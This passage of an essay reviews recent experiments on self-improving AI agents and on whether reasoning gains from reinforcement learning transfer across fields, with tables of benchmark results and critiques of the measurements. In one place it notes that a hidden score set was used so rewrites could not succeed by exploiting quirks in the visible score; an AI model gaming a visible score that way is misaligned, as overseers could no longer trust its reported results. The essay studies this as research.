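*Hyperagents* describes an attempt to do without that human help. A *task agent* does the work that is scored, and a *meta agent* reads the code and past scores and changes the code. Both are parts of a single Python program, the *hyperagent*, so the meta agent can also rewrite itself. Both start out very simple. The task agent sends the task to a language model once and returns the reply. The meta agent's instructions give the location of the code and earlier results, state how many rounds are left, and let it change anything.

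A round goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. High scorers have better odds, and agents that already have many working children have worse ones.
2. The parent's meta agent edits a copy of the whole program.
3. The system runs the copy's task agent on a few tasks and, if it does well enough, on the rest.
4. The copy joins the archive with its score.

The meta agent can't change how the system picks parents or how it scores their children.

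Zhang and colleagues ran this for 100 rounds on two domains at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot during reinforcement learning. The median test score over five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 on reward design. When the meta agent could not change itself, the scores were 0.0 and 0.213, which suggests that much of the improvement depended on that ability.

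In the robot domain, the agents practised on making a robot walk forward, but were tested on getting its torso as high as possible. A reward for walking doesn't teach a robot to jump, so the agents needed a new one, and the evolved agents nearly always wrote one that worked. This is a modest case of transfer, since both tasks used the same robot in the same simulator.

The starting score of 0.0 on paper review is misleading, because even guessing should get a fair share of accept-or-reject decisions right. The original agent scored zero because its replies were not in the format the scoring program required, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning to format answers correctly. A reviewing agent built by people scored 0.630 on the same test.

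### From paper review to olympiad mathematics

Zhang and colleagues kept back another domain to test transfer, which was grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent gets a problem, someone's solution, reference solutions and marking guidelines, and has to give the same mark as a human expert. They measured progress with a quantity they call improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M starts from a task agent A and produces up to k new task agents. The experimenters pick the one that does best on a validation set and then calculate

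imp@k = (its test score) − (A's test score)

M stays fixed, so imp@50 measures how good M is at improving task agents and excludes any further improvement in M itself.

The original hyperagent had an imp@50 of 0.0. The hyperagents that evolved on paper review and robot rewards also scored 0.0 when they first tried grading, but within 50 rounds they produced graders that scored 0.630. The DGM agents from the hand-adapted runs also had an imp@50 of 0.0, so whatever they had learned about reviewing and robots did not help them improve at grading.

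Zhang and colleagues then moved the two halves of the hyperagent separately:

| Carried over from the earlier runs | imp@50 (median of five runs) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This is learning transfer. The evolved task agents could not grade when first applied to the task, and they were of little use as a starting point. Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, which builds the task agents. Its ability to do so is a small example of what Chalmers called H′, the capacity to create systems that have an ability. The meta agent also needed experience of grading. The system repeatedly compared its graders' marks with those of human experts, and the meta agent read the results.

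The meta agents had mostly learned good laboratory practice. One wrote a program that records the score of every version and checks whether recent versions are better than older ones. It also noted that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. In a later note, it blamed an overcorrection for a version that accepted 94% of papers. Record-keeping like this works for any task that produces a score, so it isn't surprising that it helped with mathematics.

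Some of the jump to 0.630 comes from correcting the answer format, a repair that the original meta agent usually failed to make in 50 attempts. The original grading agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, as the original reviewer's were. The evolved agents may have failed the same way, since a program built to answer "accept" or "reject" will not produce a mark. The language model inside could probably grade proofs reasonably well all along, so the zeros don't prove that no grading skill carried over. A run that began with ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people, is a fairer guide to what the method adds once the format is right. After 200 rounds with a transferred meta agent, its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

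The source and target domains are also fairly similar in one respect, since reviewing a paper and grading a proof both mean reading a technical document and reaching a verdict. The agents evolved on paper review and the robot task in the same runs, so the results don't show how well a meta agent evolved on the robot task alone would have done at proof grading.

The head start also shrank when Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents go on improving themselves for 200 rounds. The transferred agents reached 0.640 and the fresh ones 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. They point out that gains are harder to make at higher scores. That may be so, but the head start would also shrink if earlier experience mostly lets an agent reach the same level sooner. Fifty rounds of grading old exam scripts also take far less time and money than fifty harvests.

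### Eight days at Weco AI

In September 2026 the company Weco AI reported a larger experiment on work closer to AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries one change after another to a piece of code, aiming to raise a score within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system then runs the new research agent on a set of tasks and keeps the rewrite only if the average score goes up.

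The tasks were training machine-learning models, solving contest-style optimisation problems, and improving other agents' harnesses. The research agent could see one set of scores as it worked, but a second, hidden set determined whether a rewrite was kept. This made it harder for a rewrite to succeed by exploiting quirks in the visible score. Every version had the same budget, so a version could score higher only by using the money better.

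Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. Most of the cost came from testing the rewrites rather than generating them.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the final agent on four benchmarks that the run had not used. The table gives each score with its standard error.

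| Benchmark | What the agent has to improve | Starting agent | Final evolved agent | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | programs for contest optimisation problems | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | entries to machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | code from machine-learning research | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
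| WeatherBench 2 | the core of a weather-forecasting model | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on every test. It also clearly beat the human-built agent on the contest problems, but its lead on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench was too small to be sure of.

Only the weather benchmark comes from a field outside the practice tasks. The agent edits the physics code of a forecasting model to better predict quantities such as surface temperature one to 15 days ahead. On all three attempts, the evolved agent made the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods. The starting agent and the human-built one got results comparable to the evolved agent's on at most one attempt out of three. This suggests that evolution made the agent more reliable at finding a solution it could already find.

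The result is encouraging, but it rests on a single task and three attempts. The subject was new to the agent, but the type of work was familiar, since it was still editing code, running it and reading a score. The repair to the irrigation controller in the farm example is transfer of roughly this kind. Somebody had also already collected the weather records needed to judge the forecasts, so the agent could learn from them within its $15 budget, without waiting a fortnight to see whether it rained.

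The rewrites help explain why the gains spread. The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far and put its entire history into each request to the language model. The final agent kept several approaches going at once, and every five steps it took the best solution and tried to improve it in a different style. It sent short summaries instead of the full history, which made its requests about seven times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter requests cost less, so the agent could try more things where money was the limit. This should help with almost any long search, whatever the subject. A few of the changes did nothing. For example, a rule for avoiding lucky high scores never affected which solution the agent chose.

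A change in behaviour also carried over. On 38 tests with code for graphics processors, Srikanth and colleagues counted how often an agent's speed-up mostly vanished, or its code crashed, when the code ran inside a real training program. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, though nobody had selected for this improvement.

However, Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting in the main run. Each accepted rewrite became the starting code for the next round, but the rewritten agent never did the editing. By the Alignment Forum's definition, this is self-improvement without much recursion. In what they call an ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues put an evolved agent from midway through the run in the outer loop, so that it did the rewriting. Its final score averaged 0.780 over three 50-step runs, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent. It seemed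 to reach that level in about 20 steps, while the human-built agent took about 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive. More runs would have cost too much.

### Lessons from scientific data

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSciBench*, tested four self-improving systems, including the one from *Hyperagents*, on problems in physics, chemistry, life sciences, and earth and space sciences. The systems practised on problems from 38 datasets. The experimenters then froze each system and gave it 20 new modelling problems, five from each science. Agents had up to six hours per problem. They received data for building a model but never saw their scores on the hidden answers.

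Scores compare the agent's error with that of a reference solution:

score = reference error / (reference error + agent's error)

An agent that matches the reference scores 0.5, one with half the reference error scores about 0.67, and a perfect one scores 1. All four systems scored between 0.49 and 0.52 before any practice.

Each system evolved separately on six different sets of practice problems, which gave 24 evolved versions. Their overall scores changed by between −3.34% and +2.62%, and half of the changes were negative. Even versions that improved overall got worse on at least eight of the 20 problems. All six versions of EvoScientist improved and all six versions of SIA-H declined. This may not reflect a real difference between the systems, because all six versions of a system are compared with the same starting score, and an error in measuring that score would shift all six results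 in the same direction. Based on the standard errors Xu and colleagues report, none of the 24 overall scores differs from its starting score by as much as two standard errors of the difference. The safest reading is that practice made no measurable difference on average.

The individual cases are more informative, because Xu and colleagues traced some of the changes to particular lessons. During practice, the system from *Hyperagents* had chosen models that looked accurate in its own checks but did worse on the hidden answers. It therefore stored a rule that statisticians often recommend, which is to submit the simplest model that scores within one standard error of the best.

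One of the new problems was to predict how much carbon dioxide flowed between the land and the air in every half-hour of 2018, given the weather at the time and three earlier years of data. The system checked each model by leaving out one year and predicting it from the other two. There were only three years to leave out, so the checks were so noisy that nearly all the models counted as tied. The simplest was the historical average for that month and time of day, which ignores the weather. The system submitted this average in two of its three runs, and in the other it blended the average with a model that did use the weather. All three runs scored worse than the system had before it learned the rule, when it fitted a model to the weather data.

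EvoScientist learned from chemistry problems to test its models in the same way that the final scoring would, and this lesson helped it in physics. Two of the physics problems required predictions beyond the range of the data, such as how a laminated material would respond later in a test. In five of six runs on these problems, the evolved agent held back the end of its data and checked whether its models could predict it. On the laminate problem, all three runs scored between 0.691 and 0.751, better than any run before evolution. The agent's average score rose by 7.28% in physics but hardly changed in chemistry.

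Both lessons are general advice about statistics, and neither mentions chemistry or carbon. The difference was whether the new problem met the conditions under which the advice works. Human researchers also misapply rules of thumb, but they can often tell when a rule gives a silly answer. A carbon flux forecast that ignores the weather should look wrong to anyone who knows how plants respond to rain. The language model presumably had that knowledge, but it still followed the rule in its memory.

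### Six games and five levels of transfer

In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a more systematic approach to distance. They used six games, two for each of the capabilities they call planning, reasoning and exploration. The planning games are Farm and a card battle called Combat. In Farm, the agent gets a price list for seeds and crops and returns a schedule of what to buy, plant and sell. There is no weather and there are no pests, so the game is a puzzle about money and time. The reasoning games are Sweepmine, a version of Minesweeper, and Hero, in which the agent has to infer hidden rules from examples. The exploration games are a maze and a version of Minecraft.

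The experimenters tested three self-improving systems. ACE writes a playbook of advice for itself, AHE can also change its tools and harness, and the third was again the system from *Hyperagents*. In each run, a system practised on one game, and the experimenters then compared the refined agent with the original on tasks progressively less similar to that game. Counts for the first four levels of similarity are out of 18, one for each pairing of the three systems and six games.

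| Level | Tasks in the comparison | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | the same tasks, played again | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | new tasks in the same game, equally hard | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | another game that needs the same capability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | a game that needs a different capability | 5 of 8 |

From G1 to G3, gains become less common with distance, as Thorndike and Woodworth might have predicted for people. The G4 figure is higher than G3's, but it is hard to compare with the rest because it covers only the *Hyperagents* system and eight pairs of games.

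Some of the transfer was large. The *Hyperagents* system scored 1.048 on Farm before any refinement, 1.179 after practising on Farm, and 1.191 after practising only on Combat. Both games reward comparing many plans before choosing one, and the system had written a program that compares complete battle plans while practising on Combat. That program still worked well when Combat got harder, whereas ACE's written advice closed only 14.5% of the gap to the reference score. Transfer between Hero and Sweepmine worked in only one direction. All three systems did better on Sweepmine after practising on Hero, but slightly worse on Hero after practising on Sweepmine.

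Agents refined on Farm or Combat played Hero better than agents refined on Hero itself. But refining the *Hyperagents* system on Hero had lowered its score there from 0.100 to 0.085, so that score was not hard to beat.

In Combat, the *Hyperagents* system scored 0.772 on new battles after practising on a single fixed battle, and 1.433 after practising on random battles of the same difficulty. This fits Baxter's result that what a learner takes from many tasks is more likely to work on the next one, at least within the same game. In Hero, the system scored slightly higher after practising on the fixed task at the same difficulty, though both scores were very low.

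Xu and colleagues also found that of 915 changes that survived to the end, 87.9% were to prompts and memory and the rest were to the harness. None altered the improver, the part that makes the improvements, even though the *Hyperagents* system could have rewritten its own. In a follow-up on Combat, they explicitly invited a similar system to change its improver, and it did. It scored 1.326, compared with 1.207 for a version whose improver they had locked. This is the kind of recursion that Good's argument depends on, but the result comes from one game.

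### Practising on new software

In all of these experiments, the experimenters chose the tasks that the systems practised on. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects its own experience of unfamiliar software. One agent proposes exercises, a second attempts them by writing short programs that operate the software, and a third checks whether the attempts worked. The second agent records what it has learned, such as a reliable procedure or an option that causes trouble. The system first explores many parts of the software in parallel, then explores the difficult parts in more depth. When it stops, the experimenters freeze its memory and give it the real tasks.

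On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer work such as editing video and booking trains, exploration raised the agent's average score from 71.97% to 78.98%. The agent completed 35 of 82 tasks perfectly, up from 31. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, it completed 34 of 67 perfectly, up from 33. Zhu and colleagues also tested the two stages of exploration, broad and deep, separately on four tasks. The average score was 65.52% with broad exploration alone, 56.50% with deep exploration alone, and 74.54% with both. On two of the four tasks, deep exploration alone scored lower than no exploration.

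The agent that sets the exercises can see the upcoming task but not its answer. When exploration didn't produce a finished result, Zhu and colleagues kept the score from before exploration, so it is hard to know how often practice would have lowered the score.

RSIAgent doesn't depend on transfer between domains as the other experiments do, because it gathers its own experience in each domain, as Yudkowsky expected his AI to do. This is unusually easy in software, where an agent can ruin a practice file and open another. However, the system never got better at exploring, because it kept using the same exploration procedure that people had designed.

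### Why the results differ

The *Hyperagents* system did well in its creators' own transfer test, badly in RecurSciBench and unevenly in SelfImprove-Bench. The results probably differ mainly because the tests measured different things. In the creators' test, the evolved meta agent had 50 rounds to build a grader in the new domain. The two benchmarks froze the evolved agent and ran it on the new tasks without further self-modification, which made them much closer to tests of skill transfer. In the creators' own experiment, moving the task agent alone had gained only 0.100, so it is unsurprising that a frozen task agent showed little benefit elsewhere. AIDE² also fits this explanation, because its evolved research agent could try things and see scores in the new domain.

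The number of rounds probably matters as well. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 rounds on the source domains before testing transfer. In RecurSciBench, Xu and colleagues ran the same system for four rounds, with one new candidate in each. If the eight-day run of AIDE² had stopped after four proposals, it would have accepted one rewrite instead of seven. A system may be able to write down a rule of thumb in four rounds but need more rounds to discover that the rule sometimes fails.

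Starting scores differed widely. A system that starts at 0.0 because of a formatting error can easily improve a lot by fixing it. In RecurSciBench, the untrained systems already did about as well as the reference solution, and further gains required better science. AIDE² started from a working agent and still improved, but by smaller amounts.

The language models differed too. All four systems in RecurSciBench ran on one fairly small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and Xu and colleagues say they haven't tested another. Weco used a stronger model to propose rewrites than to carry out the tasks. A weak model might learn worse lessons from the same experience, or it might gain more from good ones, and these experiments don't show which.

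Most tests of transfer are very small. RecurSciBench has five problems for each science, *Hyperagents* has one target domain, and AIDE² has one weather task. With so few tasks, a single lucky or bad rule can decide the result for a whole domain.

In all of these experiments the model weights stayed fixed. The agents changed only the harness, meaning the code, prompts and notes around a network that already encoded a lot of knowledge about chemistry, olympiad mathematics and weather before the first round. A better harness helped them use that knowledge, and sometimes the same harness worked with other networks. Weco's agent evolved with Gemini 3 Flash, and its gains held up in tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. But an automated AI researcher would also change how networks learn, which none of these agents could do. The resulting gains might carry over to other fields more or less than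 gains from a better harness, so other researchers train a model's weights in one field and test it in others.

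## Experiments that train a model in one field and test it in others

To look for transfer in the weights themselves, researchers have trained networks on one subject and tested them on others. Most trained them on mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answers.

### How the training works

Developers have two main ways to make a language model better at solving problems. The first is imitation, which trains the model on full worked solutions, written by people or by a stronger model, so that it becomes more likely to produce them word for word. The second is reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which needs only the problems and their final answers. The model writes its own solutions, and each gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

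Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times. Suppose it gets four of 16 attempts right. If the reward is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. The algorithm makes the text of the attempts above that average, the right ones, slightly more likely and the text of the wrong ones slightly less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, because no attempt did better than the rest. Each step can therefore only strengthen something the model already does sometimes, though many steps may add up to something it couldn't do before.

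Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built such checks for six subjects, and their account shows why mathematics and code dominate. A short program can check that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer, and a set of test cases is enough to check code. Science answers are often open-ended, so a second language model had to check whether they meant the same as the reference answer, which made the rewards noisier. Cheng and colleagues kept only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions, compared with 54,400 of about 162,000 mathematics problems.

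### Practising only mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues compared the two methods on the same mathematics problems. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights. One copy imitated solutions by a larger Qwen model, and the other learned by reinforcement from the answers alone. They then gave each copy four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical questions) and four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and spotting made-up statements. The table gives average scores in per cent, with an extra column that leaves out the planning test.

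| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other reasoning without planning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 36.6 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 37.5 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning did slightly better than imitation in mathematics and much better elsewhere. Huan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested more than 20 released models. But about two thirds of reinforcement learning's gain in other reasoning comes from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Imitation raised that score even more, to 68.6. Since both methods produced such a jump, the original model could probably already plan fairly well but didn't answer in the required form. Without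 the planning test, reinforcement learning still gained nearly ten points, while imitation gained about one.

Some of the damage from imitation may also reflect the form of the model's answers rather than a loss of ability. The score for spotting made-up statements fell from 35.7 to 2.3, although random guessing would get about half of a set of yes-or-no questions right.

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning transfers better because it disturbs the network less. After reinforcement learning, the network's internal activity on mathematics problems had moved less than half as far from the original as it had after imitation. The words whose ranking changed most were connecting words such as "But" and "So", which suggests that training changed how the model approached problems more than what it knew. But the size of the disturbance can't be the whole explanation, because on the tests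 that need little reasoning, the two copies had moved almost equally far and their scores still differed by 32 points.

### Dividing one gain by the other

One way to compare such results is to divide the gain in the new subject by the gain in the subject that the model practised:

transfer ratio = gain in the target domain / gain in the source domain

In the table, reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score by 26.1 points (from 27.7 to 53.8) and the score for other reasoning by 20.8 points (from 30.2 to 51.0). Other reasoning therefore gained 0.80 points for each point gained in mathematics. Without the planning test, this ratio falls to a little over a third. For tests that need little reasoning, the ratio is 0.29 after reinforcement learning and −1.11 after imitation, which is strong negative transfer.

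A ratio can mislead when the gain in the source domain is small. Huan and colleagues base theirs on percentage improvements, and one of their imitation models has a transfer index of 741.5%. Its mathematics score rose only from 27.7 to 32.3, while its planning score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, more than a fivefold increase. The planning test accounts for nearly all of the index.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported much less encouraging ratios. The researchers took three copies of a small model already trained to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems from a single area, either mathematics, code, or subjects that depend more on knowledge. They then tested the copies in all three areas, with medicine, law and finance among the knowledge subjects. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81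 elsewhere, a ratio of −0.58. It got better at programming but worse at the knowledge subjects. None of the three copies improved significantly outside its own area, and the one trained on knowledge subjects got worse even at those.

The gap widened with more training. After 100 steps of mathematics training, the model had gained 1.74 points in mathematics and lost 0.31 points in other fields. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47.

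Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a small Llama model from Meta, which gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 in subjects it hadn't practised, a ratio of 0.22. The second gain is statistically significant, so the training did transfer a little. Hu and colleagues still count this as another failure to generalise, because the gap between the two gains was about as large as before. The 1.41-point average also combines large changes in both directions. The model's score on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its score on MBPP, an easy programming test, fell from 56.1% to 39.5%.

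Algebra can't have taught the model medicine, so it presumably already knew many of the MedQA answers when it first scored close to chance, but didn't work through the questions or report its choices properly. Training can draw out an ability the model already had, as in this case, or add one that was missing, and researchers can't tell which happened from a test score alone.

*Breaking Barriers* also compares 18 released models with the versions their developers started from. On average, reinforcement learning had raised scores by 2.87 points in the subjects the developers trained the models on and lowered them by 3.19 points elsewhere. These averages are shaky because two of the largest gains belong to models whose starting versions are listed in the paper at only 0.5% and 5% on MBPP, a coding test. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), who trained both models, report in *Absolute Zero* that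 the starting version listed at 0.5% scored 69.3% on a stricter form of the test. If I leave out both models, the average change in the subjects used for training is −0.2 points.

Training that doesn't help with its own subject can't reveal much about transfer, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

Those experiments still disagree with the results from Huan and colleagues, probably because the models had different starting points. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been trained to continue text, so almost any training in answering questions could bring out a lot of ability it already had. The small DeepSeek model had already been trained to answer questions, which left less to bring out. Size may matter too, since the Qwen model has about nine times as many weights.

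All the tests in both studies have fixed answers, even those in medicine and law. A model can pass them without deciding how to break bad news to a patient or when to settle a case.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

If practice mostly draws out abilities a model already has, it should help most in subjects the model has read a lot about. Cheng and colleagues tested something close to this. For each of six subjects, they trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 problems from that subject. They then tested every copy on all six subjects.

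The models improved at mathematics, code and science after practising other subjects. They improved little at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it) unless they had practised those tasks, though the larger model improved modestly on tables without practising them. Cheng and colleagues think this is because pretraining, the first stage of training on ordinary text, included far more mathematics, code and science. The results fit this explanation, but it is an inference because Alibaba hasn't published the training text.

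Practice in other subjects improved scores on easy mathematics and programming tests much more than on the hardest ones. Harder practice had mixed results. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on only the harder mathematics problems, it scored 21.7% on a difficult mathematics contest, compared with 15.8% after training on the full mixture. But its score on an easy programming test was 73.1% instead of 82.3%.

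The largest differences came from zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and who owns the zebra. A 7-billion-weight model trained on all six subjects, including these puzzles, scored 39.4%. Three models that other teams had trained from the same base, on mathematics or a range of sciences, scored 1.0% or less. Because the test gives partial credit, scores this low may again be partly due to answers in the wrong form. If so, practice in mathematics hadn't taught the models the right form, which is much easier to learn than a new profession.

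Cheng and colleagues checked each model on the test tasks every ten training steps and kept the version with the best average, so the tests weren't fully held out. This would tend to make transfer look better than it is, so the poor results for logic and simulation are, if anything, more convincing.

Training on all six subjects together worked about as well as training on each one separately, and sometimes better. An AI company that has checkable problems in many fields therefore doesn't need to rely on transfer between them. But when Hu and colleagues trained on a mixture of their three areas, code scores rose by 1.91 points while scores in the other two fell.

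### A model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* is the closest of these studies to a system that improves by itself. The model invents programming problems and then solves them, much as AlphaZero learned from games against itself. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. A computer runs the code to check the answer.

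The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. It gets nothing for a problem it always or never solves. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so a problem it solves on one attempt in eight earns 0.875. This pushes the model towards problems it can only just solve. The only problem people supplied was a trivial example, a program that returns its input.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights that Alibaba had specialised for code. Its average on three standard programming tests rose from 56.6 to 61.6, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Dividing the mathematics gain of 15.2 points by the programming gain of 5.0 gives a transfer ratio of about 3. A model with 14 billion weights gained 22.8 points in mathematics and 3.6 in programming.

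The code model gained three times as much in mathematics as in programming. It more likely learned to make better use of the mathematics it had already read than learned new mathematics from programming practice. The practice may have taught it to work step by step, which helps more with a contest problem in mathematics than with code it could already write.

Zhao and colleagues contrast their result with that of six models trained on programming problems written by people. Those models gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair because four of the six started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained to answer questions, and those four lost about a point on average. The two that started from the same code model as *Absolute Zero* gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Training on self-set problems still produced far larger gains, so the method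 does seem to help.

On a Llama model, however, the same method raised programming by only 3.1 points and mathematics by 3.4. Llama started with a mathematics average of 3.4, so it may have been too weak to benefit much. Alternatively, Qwen models may be unusually easy to improve.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, by rewarding its solutions at random, whether or not they were right. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding wrong answers also helped. Llama and OLMo models didn't get this kind of benefit from random rewards.

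Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. Training instead changed how it approached the problems. Qwen often writes a short program as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the program, and it tends to do better when it writes one. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that under spurious rewards, the share of answers containing such a program rose from about 65% to more than 90%.

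The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to a limit in GRPO that stops any one update from changing a word's probability by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, but a word at 0.9 can rise to 1. Random rewards push words up and down about equally, but the limit cuts off more of the upward pushes for rare words than for common ones. The model therefore does more of what it already tended to do, which in Qwen's case happened to be useful.

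Other researchers have proposed different explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test problems during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise describes a switch inside the network from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies the effect on training problems that the researchers believe Qwen had not seen, and argues that random rewards mainly make the model's output less varied. Each explanation may be partly right, and in all of them the network already contained the useful material before the training began.

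The size of the effect is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reported gains from reinforcement learning, including these, look large because researchers measured the original models badly. Shao and colleagues started from a score of 49.4% on MATH-500, whereas Zhao and colleagues report 64.2% for the same model. Measured from the higher figure, the gain from random rewards would be 6.6 points instead of 21.4. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues themselves report that a meaningless prompt could improve the score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt without any training.

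### Drawing out ability and adding it

Researchers can partly distinguish new abilities from more reliable existing ones by giving the original model more attempts. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If training raises the success rate on one attempt but the original model catches up when both have many attempts, the training has mostly made an existing ability more reliable.

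Cheng and colleagues ran this comparison on their models trained on all six subjects. On a mathematics contest, the smaller original model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the larger one never did. On zebra puzzles, both trained models solved puzzles that the originals didn't, which suggests that training had added a new ability, but their training had included zebra puzzles. In this study, the clearest sign of a new ability therefore comes from practice in the same domain, while transfer between domains shows up most clearly in subjects the models already knew a lot about.

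Drawing out an ability can still be very useful. Suppose the programmer in charge of a farm has read a great deal about wheat but tends to answer without thinking. Months of programming practice might teach it to check its work, and it would farm better from the first day. That counts as skill transfer, but the improvement depends on what people have written about wheat.

A gain that comes from using existing knowledge more reliably may also be hard to repeat. Once a system has this ability, its successor starts with it and must improve in some other way. This would fit the small and negative ratios that Hu and colleagues found in a model that had already learned to reason, although much larger models might behave differently.

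To show that a model's gains transfer without domain-specific experience, researchers need to compare it with a copy trained on random rewards, rather than with the same model before training. If training on mathematics with correct rewards raises a law score by six points, and training with random rewards raises it by five, then at most one point comes from getting better at mathematics. A cleaner test would use a field that didn't exist when pretraining ended, such as a newly invented game with its own tactics. Researchers could train some copies on mathematics with correct rewards and others with random ones, then compare how well they play their first game and how fast they improve over the next hundred.

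## How evenly released models have improved across fields

Companies train the models they release on many subjects at once, so benchmark scores alone can't show whether gains in one field helped another. The scores do show how closely progress in different fields has matched and where it has diverged.

### Extracting a general factor

To look for a general factor in AI models, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They put the columns on a common scale and search for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This sum is the first principal component. (Factor analysis, a close relative, also separates out the variation that belongs to a single test, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains.) If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the total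 variation is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

where k is the number of benchmarks. Five unrelated benchmarks would give 20%, and five that all correlate at 0.71 would give 77%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyzes the scores of 19 models on five tests covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, far more than g, the general factor in human intelligence tests, does in people.

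Much of this correlation reflects when the models were released. A model from 2023 does worse on almost any test than one from 2025, so two abilities that rose over the same years would look correlated even if neither affected the other. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The average correlation was still 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. Models that were good at arithmetic for their release date were usually good at science too.

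Larger samples give somewhat lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that the largest factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) found a share of almost 70% among 65 models on 163 tasks. These shares are hard to compare because adding tests lowers the share even if the correlations stay the same. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the formula gives 60% for five tests and 51% for forty.

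Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether the pattern could be used to predict scores. They fitted a statistical model, with one general ability and several narrower ones, to the answers of 55 language models. Given a new language model's answers to 16 questions, the statistical model could predict scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below seven percentage points, though it already contained information about how hard those tasks were. As with g in people, successful prediction doesn't mean that one skill produced another.

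The research institute Epoch AI uses the same regularity to build its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. The index assumes that
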